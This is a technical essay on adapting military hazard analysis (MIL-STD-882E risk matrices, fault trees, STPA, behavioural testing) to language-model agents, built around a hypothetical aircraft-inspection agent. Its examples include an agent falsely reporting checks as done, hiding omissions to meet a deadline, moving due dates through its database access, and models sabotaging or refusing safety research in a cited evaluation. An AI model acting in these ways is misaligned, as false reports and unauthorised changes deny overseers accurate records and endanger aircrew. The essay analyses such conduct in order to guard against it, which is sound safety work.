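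The researchers tested Codex's abilities before they rated any risk. Hazard analysis normally relies on engineers knowing what a system can do and how it fails, which nobody yet knew for such models. The tests drew on properties that software engineers use to describe demanding specifications. Codex did fairly well when a task involved two or three interdependent variables and struggled with four or more. It produced no correct code for tasks in which several processes had to share resources safely, and it struggled with designs that spanned several modules. A human expert had to interpret and classify the outputs.

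The team then looked for hazards in six sources: applications, alignment, system design and implementation, regulatory and legal oversight, defense and security, and economic and environmental impacts. They used "alignment" to mean how closely the model's behavior matches what its users intend.

For severity, they kept four numbered categories but renamed the lower two Major and Minor. They also removed the dollar thresholds and defined four kinds of loss:

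- Direct harm covers physical, emotional and psychological injury and damage to property or the environment, and also denial of important services, infringement of human rights and the erosion of social and democratic structures.
- Incitement, manipulation or radicalization means that the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others, or joining extremist acts.
- Discriminatory harm means that the output contributes to systemic harm against a group.
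- Consequential error means that the output leads people or institutions into misjudgments that damage quality of life.

A distorted intelligence assessment can be classed as a consequential error, which the new table rates Critical if it affects many individuals and Major if it affects a few. Disclosing patient records could count as an infringement of human rights. Mission failure still does not clearly fit any category.

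However, the table lists direct harm under Catastrophic without saying how much harm is required. One of the team's examples of direct harm is abusive text that causes someone to suffer. Read literally, the table puts that text in the same category as a death, although "injury" to a few individuals is only Major. The dollar thresholds in MIL-STD-882E are crude, but two engineers who agree on a repair bill will choose the same category.

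Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample entries, each with a code before and after the proposed controls:

| Hazard source | Hazard | Before | Main controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application in safety-critical systems | Codex helps malicious actors build aerospace or weapons systems | 1E | Limits on the rate of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Application, all uses | Codex writes code with biases that disproportionately harm or benefit some groups | 2B | Access policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | 2C |
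| Alignment | Codex adds further bugs when the user's own code contains bugs | 2B | Code-analysis tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C |

The third entry describes a behavioral tendency, although it doesn't use that term. The model tends to produce worse code when given buggy input, and the team logged this tendency as the hazard itself. The possible outcome is software that compromises its users' security and privacy.

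In the first entry, the severity falls from Catastrophic to Major while the likelihood stays the same. This is odd, because limits on requests might make it less likely that someone completes a weapon with Codex's help, but they wouldn't make the weapon less deadly. The likelihood was already at E, the lowest level for a hazard that still exists, so severity was the only part of the code left to lower.

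The team rated likelihood on the standard's A to E scale, using the verbal description of each level and the results of the ability tests because numerical data were not always available. This works best where the model lacks an ability that the harm requires. The team rated the weapons entry E because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. They expected that risk to grow as models improved. Ability tests are much less informative about how often a model will add bugs that it could have avoided, and the published entry for that harm is rated B without a count to support it.

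The codes lead to one of four decisions: stop operations and fix the problem at once, refer the risk to upper management, accept it after management review, or accept it without review. These bands are stricter than the standard's High, Serious, Medium and Low for three codes. 3A moves from the second band to the first, and 2D and 3C move from the third to the second. The drop from 2B to 2C in the last two sample entries therefore changes the decision from stopping operations to referring the risk to upper management. That is a large change for one step, especially since the team called the size of each control's effect an open question.

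Khlaaf herself criticized the framework a year later. She found it unclear how to carry out such an assessment across many applications, particularly for general-purpose models, and considered the hazard sources too general for identifying hazards systematically. She proposed using operational design domains, with a separate assessment for each use. She also added asset losses to the severity table, described as significant, moderate or negligible rather than in sums of money. This restores a kind of harm that the 2022 table had largely dropped, but assessors must still decide where "moderate" ends. Her concern about assessing a model across many applications fits the travel-voucher example, because an assessor who rates "the model" for a false report of completion has no basis for choosing between Catastrophic and Negligible.

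### Changing the tables

OpenAI could rewrite the table as it liked because it was assessing its own commercial service. A program working under MIL-STD-882E needs formal approval to change the definitions of severity and probability, and the new definitions must derive from the standard's tables, just as a different risk matrix must. Approval follows the policy of the program's Component, the military department or defense agency it belongs to. The Department of Defense applies the rule again when an official accepts the risk.

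The standard doesn't specify how close a derived table has to be to the original. Adding a criterion to an existing category, such as "disclosure of the medical records of 10,000 or more people" under Critical, would probably qualify, because the existing criteria stay in the same categories. The 2022 table is a harder case because it drops the dollar amounts and replaces "at least three personnel" with "multiple people", though it keeps the four levels and most of the wording on death, disability and the environment. An approving official could reasonably object that some mishaps would change category for reasons unrelated to language models.

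The argument for new criteria is that the existing ones miss most of what an office agent can do wrong. If 50 programs each deploy such an agent and each rates its worst behavior as Negligible or leaves it out, their ratings will be comparable but almost useless. Also, without a rating, nobody has to look for a safeguard, and no official has to sign for the remaining risk.

However, officials use the ratings to compare programs, which is harder when programs use different criteria. Suppose one program adds "failure of a major mission" to the Catastrophic criteria, and its parts-ordering agent is rated 1C, a High risk that needs the users' formal concurrence. A second program runs the same agent with the original table and has no entry for it. To an official who oversees both, the first program looks far more dangerous, although its engineers were only more thorough. Also, if late deliveries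 and leaked lists are rated Catastrophic alongside crashes, the people who accept risks may stop treating that rating as a warning about deaths.

A separate scale avoids most of this. The program leaves the standard's tables unchanged and rates mission failure, misjudgment and disclosure from M1 to M4 in extra columns of the same log. The crash that a false closure could cause stays a 1 in every program, and the leaked list of grounded aircraft gets an M2, which readers are unlikely to mistake for a risk to life. The standard allows this, since it encourages other disciplines to use its method and coordinate their work without making safety engineers responsible for their hazards. Security staff, for instance, could handle disclosure.

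The standard's rules on accepting risk don't apply to the separate scale, so an M1 could stay in the log with nobody obliged to act. When the program documents its safety approach at the start, it can fix this by naming the official who must accept risk at each M level. If many programs write similar scales, the new criteria would be better placed in a revision of the standard itself, which would change the table for everyone and keep the ratings comparable.

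## Tracing a tendency to a mishap: fault trees and control-structure analysis

The engineers have rated a crash after a false closure as Catastrophic, so the risk level depends on how likely the crash is. A false closure leads to a crash only if the skipped check mattered and everyone who could still notice the problem misses it. Engineers can trace such a sequence with a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of events they already know about. They can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback, including cases where nothing has failed.

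### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top. The analyst works down from it, asking at each level what would cause the event above, and joins the causes with gates. An AND gate means all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the top event is a fire in an engine bay. A fire needs both leaked fuel and a missing heat shield, so an AND gate joins them. The fuel could leak from a worn seal or a cracked hose, so an OR gate one level down joins those two causes. If the seal leaks on one flight in 1,000 and the hose on two in 1,000, the chance of at least one leak is 0.001 + 0.002 − (0.001 × 0.002), or about 0.003. If the shield is missing on one flight in 100, the chance of a fire is 0.003 × 0.01, or 0.00003 per flight.

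The analyst also identifies the minimal cut sets, which *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of basic events that can lead to the top event. The fire has two minimal cut sets. One is a worn seal with a missing shield, and the other is a cracked hose with a missing shield. Both include the missing shield, so securing the shield protects against either leak.

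Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the events are independent. If engine vibration both cracks hoses and loosens shields, the two failures will coincide more often than the calculated one flight in 50,000.

The leading guide to fault trees was written for nuclear power, but according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), engineers came to use it in every field that adopted the method.

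### Random parts and systematic software

Fault trees suit parts that wear out, because engineers can measure how often they fail. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 seals for 1,000 hours each and five leak, the rate is about five leaks per million hours. The next batch should leak at the same rate if the design and conditions of use stay the same.

Software failures are systematic. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) traces them to errors in the requirements, such as a set of conditions nobody anticipated, or in the implementation, such as a coding mistake. Predicting software's reliability therefore means predicting when the conditions that expose an error will occur. Paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E similarly says that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", and gives as one reason that software is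 generally specific to its application.

That reason applies only partly to a language model. Thousands of applications may use the same weights, so there can be plenty of history of the model's use. But the agent's tendency depends on the situation, and a good record with travel vouchers is little evidence of how it will handle a long checklist at the end of a shift. A rate measured in tests that reproduce the agent's work would be more relevant.

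The difference between random and systematic failure matters most for redundancy. If each of two pumps fails at random on one flight in 100, both fail on about one in 10,000. Suppose the operator runs two copies of the inspection agent and closes a record only if both agree. In 2 percent of records, the last check is missing and all the others have evidence. Each copy falsely approves half of these and makes no other errors, so each is wrong on 1 percent of all records. If the copies' errors were independent across all records, both would be wrong on 0.01 percent. But the errors all fall within the same 2 percent. Even if they are independent there, both copies are wrong on a quarter of those records, which is 0.5 percent of all records and 50 times as many.

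Khlaaf considers fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems for this reason. She argues that methods that assume random failures don't uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones. NASA's guidance on software fault trees, however, recommends them for finding how errors, or even normal functioning, can lead to hazards. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a tree can show how a false closure leads to a crash even if nobody knows how often the agent closes records falsely. The mistake is to assign the agent a failure rate as if it were a seal.

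### The rule of probability 1

The analyst still has to assign a probability to the software event. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, an analyst who has no analysis or assurance work to justify a lower figure must give each software error a probability of 1, which means assuming that the software always fails. The handbook introduces the rule with the word "traditionally" and cites no source, so the rule seems to come from older practice. The rule does not appear in the mandatory sections of MIL-STD-882E, although Section 4 refers readers to the handbook for guidance on software analyses.

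In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, a defense industry conference presentation, Smith (2018) quotes the handbook and applies its rule. Smith sets the software's failure probability to 1, each hardware failure's to one in 10,000, and each operator error's to one in 1,000, then calculates the probability of the top event, the accident. If that probability is also 1, nothing outside the software would prevent the accident. Smith uses the result to check the software control category, the rating of the software's authority that the standard uses in place of a failure probability.

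Smith's main case is a fictitious launcher whose top event is an inadvertent launch. With the probability of each software event set to 1, the probability of a launch is about one in a million, so hardware and operators provide most of the protection. With the software probabilities set to 0.1, it drops to about four in a trillion, some 270,000 times lower. If each cut set contained only one software event, the drop could be no more than tenfold. The tree must therefore multiply the probabilities of several software events, which is valid only if the events are independent, and they probably aren't in an agent whose actions all come from the same weights.

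### The tree for a false closure

For the inspection agent, the top event is a crash that follows from a false closure. Four events meet at a single AND gate, and all the values are illustrative:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent closes the record with a required check not done | 1 |
| The missed check would have found a defect | 0.01 |
| A later human check misses the defect | 0.1 |
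| The defect causes a mishap | 0.01 |
| All four (the product) | 0.00001 per closure |

Over the 4,000 closures in one aircraft's life, this gives a probability of about 0.04. In Appendix A's example numerical levels, Probable runs from 0.01 up to 0.1, so the risk assessment code is 1B, which is High in the matrix.

The verbal descriptions of the levels lead to a different rating. They define Probable as an event that will occur several times in the life of an item, and a 4 percent chance is far below that. An engineer using only these descriptions might choose Remote ("unlikely, but possible"), which would make the risk Serious. Across the fleet, however, the same figures mean 20 crashes in 20 years, which few people would call unlikely. The rest of this example uses the Appendix A numbers for one aircraft's life.

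The value of 1 also covers more than the model's behavior. A false closure happens only if a mechanic doesn't do a check and the agent hides the omission, but the handbook's rule concerns only the software. The operator could split the event in two and use workshop records to estimate the probability of a missed check. Keeping it as a single event makes the result more pessimistic.

The other values could be wrong in the opposite direction. The miss rate for the later human check is the least certain, because an inspector who sees a closed record may look less carefully. If inspectors miss half of the defects instead of a tenth, the expected number of crashes rises to 0.2 per aircraft life, and the probability level becomes Frequent. Closures for the same aircraft also aren't fully independent, because an agent that marks the same wing-fitting check as done at every inspection leaves the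 same crack to grow.

### What the conservative result is good for

The calculation assumes nothing favorable about the model, so it stays valid when the developer releases a new version. It also isolates what the rest of the system contributes. Two of the three remaining values describe how often aircraft have defects and how dangerous those defects are. The third describes the only safeguard, a later human check that misses one defect in ten. Suppose the operator adds an independent comparison of the required checks with the mechanics' signatures, and this catches 99 of every 100 false closures. The operator can then show, without testing the model, that the probability falls to 0.0004 per aircraft life, which is Remote, and that the risk falls to Serious.

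The tree's result is proportional to the probability of a false closure, so without the extra safeguard, that probability would have to drop below one in 40 to bring the level down to Remote. Any value between one in four and one in 40 gives Occasional, which is still High for a Catastrophic mishap. A developer who halves the rate of false closures from 20 to 10 percent therefore improves the model but doesn't change the risk level.

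The rule also keeps the operator from counting a second agent as a safeguard before there is evidence that it works. If the operator adds one to audit the first, its failure also gets a probability of 1, which leaves the result unchanged.

Programs have good reasons to resist the rule. Taken literally, it implies that the agent has never closed a record correctly, which anyone who works with it knows is false. Money spent on testing and improving the model also doesn't change the result, as long as the analyst refuses to credit that work. The program must then either get the users' formal concurrence for a High risk that its own staff consider exaggerated or redesign the system around the software. Smith recommends additional hardware controls or operator checks, which could also reduce the software analysis required, but accepts that these aren't always feasible.

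The Department of Defense's handbook reports that, as a compromise, several programs were assigning "statistical weights" to software events based on how well they had completed their hazard analysis and assurance tasks. It says the approach is gaining acceptance, but that assigning probabilities to software failures is "not a mature discipline" and must use sound statistical methods. It also lists work that could justify a lower value, such as identifying a specific failure mechanism, designing a control for it and verifying that control.

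For the inspection agent, engineers can do that work on the code that receives uploads and on the database permissions, but not in the same way on the tendency to close records falsely, because that tendency has no identifiable place in the weights. Credit for well-tested upload code shouldn't lower the value assigned to the model's judgment.

A value of 1 is conservative only about how often a known event happens. The tree for false closures has no branch for an agent that moves a due date, and changing the values of the existing events doesn't correct that omission.

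### STPA in four steps

STPA is a way to look for the missing branches. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, developed it from the view that many accidents come from inadequate control of a system whose parts all work. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its practical guide. The basic unit is a control loop, which *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes as a controller that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be a person or a machine. It has a process model, which is its current picture of the process, and a control algorithm that picks an action based on that picture. An unsafe action can come from a wrong picture, a wrong decision or both, even if every component works as designed.

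**Step 1: Losses and hazards.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the system-level hazards that could lead to them. For the inspection agent, the losses are death or injury and damage to an aircraft. The hazard is the one already in the log, and the analysts restate it as a constraint. If a required check hasn't been done, the system must keep the aircraft on the ground or make sure the release staff know.

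In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Mechanics work on the aircraft and upload evidence. The agent marks checks, sends queries and closes records. The release staff decide whether the aircraft flies. Above them, supervisors can message the agent, and the operator's engineers set its instructions, permissions and success measures.

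The drawing already shows two gaps. The release staff see that a record is closed, but not how much evidence supports the closure. The engineers see how many records the agent closes within 24 hours, but nobody routinely tells them when a closure turns out to be false.

**Step 3: Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts ask when it would be hazardous. Thomas (2024), who applied the method to an autonomous aircraft, uses four headings: the controller doesn't provide the action, provides it, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Two of the agent's actions give these results:

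| Heading | Close the record | Query the mechanic |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No hazard; the aircraft waits | The agent doesn't ask about a check that has no evidence |
| Provided | The agent closes the record when a required check has not been done | The agent asks the mechanic to "confirm" the check, which invites a yes |
| Wrong time or order | The agent closes the record before the last upload arrives | The agent asks only after closing the record |
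| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doesn't apply to a single act | The agent gives up after one unanswered message |

**Step 4: Loss scenarios.** The analysts then work out why each unsafe action might occur. A closure with a required check not done has at least these explanations:

- The upload system attaches a photograph from another aircraft, so the agent works from false evidence.
- The evidence is correct and one item is missing, but the agent treats an almost complete list as complete.
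- The agent's own notes record that the check is missing, but it closes the record because the 24-hour deadline is near.
- A supervisor tells the agent that the mechanic did the check, and the agent accepts this without new evidence.

The analysts also consider what happens after the agent acts. The agent might correctly reopen a record while the release desk's screen still shows yesterday's status. The aircraft is then as dangerous as if the model had made a mistake.

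The scenarios need different remedies. The first needs a check that each photograph belongs to the right aircraft. The third needs a different measure of success, since better evidence wouldn't help an agent that has already recorded the gap in its notes. A fault tree with a single box marked "false closure" would hide this difference.

The control structure can include the people who maintain the model. Hong and colleagues' analysis of the trail-recommendation application covered the data scientists who change the language model or its instructions. One unsafe action was upgrading the model without thorough analysis, which might happen if the data scientists relied on the new version's improvements and didn't assess how it worked with the rest of the system. Hong and colleagues also found that nothing in their planned monitoring ensured that anyone would regularly look at the dashboard.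 The inspection operator could make either mistake.

The researchers also describe traditional STPA as labor-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake. Even a thorough analysis gives no probabilities, so it would be the same whether the supervisor scenario happened every week or never.

### A case study on retrieval-augmented models

Engineers had begun applying STPA to language systems some years earlier. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) identified the losses, control structure and loss scenarios of a natural-language system for the Aerospace Corporation. A defense webinar, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), recommended the method for evaluating combined risks across disciplines. In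 *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) proposed it for the most advanced models, noting that the developers of these models did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail.

The most developed defense example is *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), a case study on the website of the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC). Charnetzki and Pomales worked for the Pentagon's office for developmental testing. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Their use case is a fictional system that helps intelligence analysts find patterns and answer questions from senior leaders, which they explain by analogy to business intelligence.

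They combined STPA with model-based systems engineering, which represents a system in linked diagrams instead of separate documents. The combination was meant to solve practical problems. Even experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch, long lists overwhelmed the program managers, and existing lists of AI risks often didn't define hazards in a way testers could use.

The proposed reference model has four stages: a user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts or makes a decision based on it, and harm may follow. Hazards can enter at the query, through improper or malicious use, and at the output, which can be incorrect, incomplete, biased, too certain or unacceptable in content. The safeguards between stages are controls on access and input, ways to detect a bad output, ways to override it, and users who rely on the system neither too much nor too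 little.

From this model they derived six critical scenarios. In their procedure, AI experts judge how prevalent each hazard is likely to be, and users or mission experts judge its effect. The fictional system received these ratings:

| Scenario | AI technical risk | Mission impact |
|---|---|---|
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High |
| A malicious user generates malicious content | High | Moderate |
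| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| Users can't correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High |
| A user engages in unauthorized use | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

The top scenario is the closest to a false closure. Charnetzki and Pomales propose tests for it at several levels of access. Testers with access only to the whole system can watch whether users notice bad outputs. If they also have access to its components, they can measure whether the software retrieves the right documents and whether the answer is faithful to them. A faithfulness test of the inspection agent would show whether its marks match the uploads.

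The ratings are expert judgments about an invented system, and the study reports no test results or probabilities. It contributes a reusable way to decide what to test first. In the reference model, a human decision comes between the output and the harm. An agent with a database account can change a due date before anyone reads its output, so a program that adopts the model for agents would need to add a path without that decision.

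### Leveson's objections to the risk matrix

The case study began with STPA but ended by ranking hazards on two scales, much as a risk matrix does. Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (*Journal of System Safety*, 2019) uses the MIL-STD-882E matrix to show what can go wrong with such rankings. She thinks the biggest problem is likelihood, which she considers impossible to predict accurately because past data describe older systems, new systems contain more software, and people change how they use a system over time.

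She also objects that engineers filling in the matrix often rate single component failures instead of hazards, leave out combinations, and assume that operators will notice a problem and respond correctly. The last objection applies to the inspection agent's tree, where the later human check reduces the result tenfold.

Leveson's evidence comes from projects where her group compared STPA with the official assessment. For an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter, the official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as Catastrophic but Improbable. The only safeguards it took into account were redundant hardware and rigorous software development. Redundancy protects against wear but not design errors, and Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements, which rigorous development doesn't correct. Using STPA, her group found realistic and fairly likely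 scenarios for every failure that the official assessment had rated as improbable.

Another Black Hawk example concerns the auxiliary power unit, which the crew may need for blade de-icing after losing a generator. The official report covered a mechanical failure of the unit. STPA also found a case in which the unit works but the crew doesn't switch on its generator. Similarly, the inspection agent may not query the mechanic even when the software works.

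Leveson's most striking case is a naval vessel with a software-intensive positioning system. The vessel went into service based on the official assessment, without regard to the STPA results, and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. According to Leveson, the accident resembled a scenario that STPA had identified.

This evidence supports her claim that official assessments leave out important paths, but it is weaker support for the claim that STPA estimates risk better. Leveson calls the evidence anecdotal, the comparisons come from the method's own developers, and she doesn't report how many of the scenarios STPA identified never happened. She also says she knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, so data is lacking for both methods.

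Some of her objections don't depend on those cases. The categories are so broad that very different risks can receive the same code, and moving the boundaries between them can change the ranking. Psychological research has also shown that people judge an event unlikely when they can't easily imagine how it would happen. An engineer may rate an agent moving a due date as Improbable only because they have never seen one do it.

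### Why acceptance still needs a ranking

An official can't accept or reject a risk from a list of scenarios alone, because they have to decide which risks to fix first and which ones justify delaying the system. The Department of Defense also requires the standard's risk codes, or an approved alternative, when the official accepts a risk.

Leveson's article accepts the need for a ranking and proposes two changes to the matrix. Engineers should rate hazards instead of failures, and they should base likelihood on the strength of the available controls. Her sample scale ranks four kinds of controls from best to worst: designs that eliminate a cause, designs that make it less frequent, measures that detect and mitigate it, and training and procedures.

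Gregorian and Yoo (2021) developed the idea into an alternative to the MIL-STD-882E matrix in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. They use the effectiveness of mitigation as a proxy for probability. Their stated aim is to help decision-makers determine risk levels.

The proxy is useful early in a project, when nobody has data, but it isn't a probability. Suppose one agent falsely closes one record in ten, another falsely closes one in a million, and both operators check closures against signatures. The control is equally strong for both, but the danger differs by a factor of 100,000. The scale could also give the same rank to a signature check that catches 90 percent of false closures and one that catches 99.9 percent. Leveson concedes that her scale may be too simple and suggests grading the controls within each rank, which would help distinguish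 the two signature checks but not the two agents.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* is more moderate. It advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, but describes it as useful for picking out issues that need closer study. It is reasonable to use a matrix the same way for the inspection agent. STPA can then identify the paths to a mishap, and a fault tree can show how each path affects the risk.

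The due-date scenario shows how the two methods can work together. Suppose the engineers use STPA and find that the agent can postpone a hose inspection through its database account. They add this path to the tree and, with no evidence about the model, set its probability to 1. They keep the other illustrative values, except that the later human check's chance of missing the defect rises from 0.1 to 1, because inspectors use the same altered date and don't look at the hose. The probability of a crash becomes 0.0001 for each postponed inspection. If the agent did this at all 4,000 closures, the expected number of crashes would be 0.4 per aircraft life, ten times the figure for false closures. The level would rise from Probable to Frequent because the new path bypasses the human check that the engineers had counted on.

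## Estimating likelihood from behavioral tests

If engineers set the probability of a false closure to 1, an agent that errs once in a million closures gets the same rating as one that errs every time. To tell the two apart, the operator has to measure how often the agent errs and work out how often an error causes a crash.

### Probability levels

This table sets the Department of Defense's verbal descriptions of the probability levels beside the example numbers from Appendix A, which are optional:

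| Level | Life of one item | Fleet or inventory | Example probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 0.1 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected | One in a million to under 0.001 |
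| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it won't occur | Unlikely, but possible | Under one in a million |
| Eliminated (F) | Can't occur | Can't occur | None |

The numerical bands for Probable and Occasional each cover a factor of ten, but the band for Remote covers a factor of 1,000, so two risks whose probabilities differ several hundredfold can both be rated Remote.

Each probability level describes how likely a mishap is, not how often a behavior occurs. Section 4 makes the two easy to confuse because it has engineers assess the likelihood of a mishap but then recommends data on the rate of occurrence "for the hazard". Tests of language models almost always measure rates of behavior, so someone has to convert those rates into the likelihood of a mishap.

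### From a behavior rate to a mishap rate

The conversion is a chain of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened:

P(mishap) = P(situation) × P(behavior in that situation) × P(nobody catches it) × P(harm if nobody does)

For the inspection agent, the situation is a record with a required check missing. Suppose 2 percent of records are like this, and the agent closes 1 in 200 of them anyway. It then falsely closes 1 record in 10,000. The fault tree supplies the other probabilities: 0.01 that a skipped check hides a defect, 0.1 that a later human check misses the defect, and 0.01 that the defect causes a mishap. These figures are all illustrative.

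0.02 × 0.005 × 0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000000001, or one mishap in a billion closures.

Each factor needs its own source of evidence. Workshop records show how often checks are missing, and a propensity evaluation shows what the agent does when one is. The operator could estimate how many defects the later check misses by planting harmless ones and counting those it fails to catch. Maintenance history provides the rest.

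The chain also shows why a published rate means little without its denominator. A tester who plants a gap in every record would report that this agent falsely closes 0.5 percent of them, while one who uses ordinary records would report 0.01 percent. Both figures would be correct, but an engineer who multiplied the first by all 4,000 closures in an aircraft's life would overstate the expected number of false closures fiftyfold.

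### Choosing the exposure

One mishap in a billion closures sounds Improbable, and per closure it is. The level rises as the exposure grows:

| Exposure | Closures | At least one false closure | Mishap | Risk level if Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closure | 1 | 0.0001 (Remote) | 0.000000001 (Improbable) | Medium |
| One aircraft's life | 4,000 | 0.33 (Frequent) | 0.000004 (Remote) | Serious |
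| One year of the fleet | 100,000 | Almost 1 (Frequent) | 0.0001 (Remote) | Serious |
| The fleet's life | 2 million | Almost 1 (Frequent) | 0.002 (Occasional) | High |

The same agent with the same safeguards is thus a Medium, Serious or High risk depending on the denominator. An engineer who rated the probability of the behavior over an aircraft's life, rather than that of the mishap, would get Frequent and therefore a High risk, even though the behavior almost never causes harm.

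Appendix A leaves the choice of denominator open. According to the Department of Defense, it can be the life of one item, a number of missile firings or flight hours, miles driven, or years of service. A note adds that programs should define the size of the fleet. For a part such as a brake, the life of one item is a natural choice because each aircraft has its own brakes. It is less clear what counts as one item for the agent. If the item is the aircraft, its life contains 4,000 closures. If it is the installed agent, one item serves all 500 aircraft, and its life contains as many closures as the operator gives it.

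Counting exposure by model version would make this worse because developers replace models quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December 2026 British government testers had evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A program that started a new exposure with each version could keep every rating low by updating often, without making the aircraft any safer. It is better to use the same exposure as for the other entries in the hazard log, probably one aircraft's life, and to record the fleet figure beside it. The fleet figure matters more for the agent than for a brake because one flaw in the model affects every aircraft at once.

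### Busy weeks and the assumption of independence

Now suppose that, instead of all closures being alike, 5 percent fall in surges, such as the days before a deployment, when mechanics work long shifts. During a surge, a tenth of the records lack a check and the agent closes a tenth of those, so 1 closure in 100 is false. The inspectors are also in a hurry and miss half of the defects.

The chance of a mishap at a surge closure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 2 million, which is 500 times the ordinary figure. Over the fleet's life, the 100,000 surge closures contribute 0.05 and the other 1.9 million contribute about 0.002. The total is about 0.05, so the probability level rises from Occasional to Probable, and surges account for about 96 percent of the risk. For a Catastrophic mishap, the risk is High at either probability level. For a Critical one, such as a brake failure that puts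 three people in hospital, the risk would rise from Serious to High.

An engineer who knew only the averages would underestimate the risk. Across all closures, the agent errs at a rate of about 0.0006, and the later check misses 12 percent of defects. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them assumes that the agent's errors and the inspectors' errors are independent. For one year of the fleet, this gives a mishap probability of 0.0007, which is Remote and makes the risk Serious. Because both kinds of error peak in the same weeks, the correct probability is 0.0026, which is Occasional and makes the risk High.

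The remedy is to calculate the chain separately for each condition that affects more than one link, and add the results. This requires knowing which conditions those are. The STPA scenarios help identify them, such as a deadline or an insistent supervisor that can sway both the agent and the inspectors.

### What clean tests can show

The measured link is the agent's behavior, and the best possible result is no false closures. Even that result doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all produce no false closures is (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence find the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent and rule out any higher rate. When p is small, that value is about 3/n.

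About 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.001, and about 3 million support the claim that it is below one in a million. If one run fails with a false closure, the operator needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to support the 0.001 claim.

The barriers reduce the number of test runs the operator needs. To rate the mishap as Remote over the fleet's life, with the ordinary barrier values and no surges, the operator must show a false-closure rate below 0.00005, which takes about 60,000 clean runs. Observing the mishap rate directly would take billions. With only 3,000 clean runs, the operator can't claim a mishap probability below 0.02 over the fleet's life, which is rated Probable.

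These bounds hold only if the test runs resemble the agent's actual work. If the operator draws 3,000 test records at random from all closures, only about 150 come from surges. If the agent makes false closures at a rate of 1 in 100 during surges, there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 150 shows one. Even if all 150 are clean, they rule out only rates above 2 percent during surges. The operator would learn more by testing surge records separately and in greater numbers.

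The runs must also be independent. A language model's output can vary between runs on the same record, but 100 runs on each of 30 records mostly show how the agent handles those 30 records. If it nearly always treats a given record the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. However, two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused safety-related tasks. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show how the model would have done the work. If the inspection agent declines to process a record, the operator should likewise exclude it from the count of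 clean runs.

Hegna (2019), in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, objects that MIL-STD-882E rates hardware by probability and software by how its developers built it, so officials can't compare the two. He proposes that safety engineers run random samples of a program's possible sequences of operation, tolerate no errors, and convert the result into a failure rate with a stated confidence. Hegna, a retired safety engineer, describes his work as "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy", without peer review. His objection applies with some force to language models, whose behavior varies from run to run. But his method depends on a sample that matches actual use, which is hard to get for an agent that meets new situations.

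### The limits of testing for very rare failures

The cost of repeated runs soon becomes an obstacle. In the cyber test that Help Net Security describes, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and 3 million would cost about $500 million. Closing an inspection record is a much shorter job, but testers can afford fewer runs as agents work on their own for longer.

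Two papers from 1993 made the general argument for conventional software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered systems in which a failure could kill people directly, such as flight controls. Designers of such systems often aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. Running the software for that long would take about 114,000 years with one copy, or 114 years with 1,000 copies. Testing at that scale is impossible, and the testing must start over after any correction to the software.

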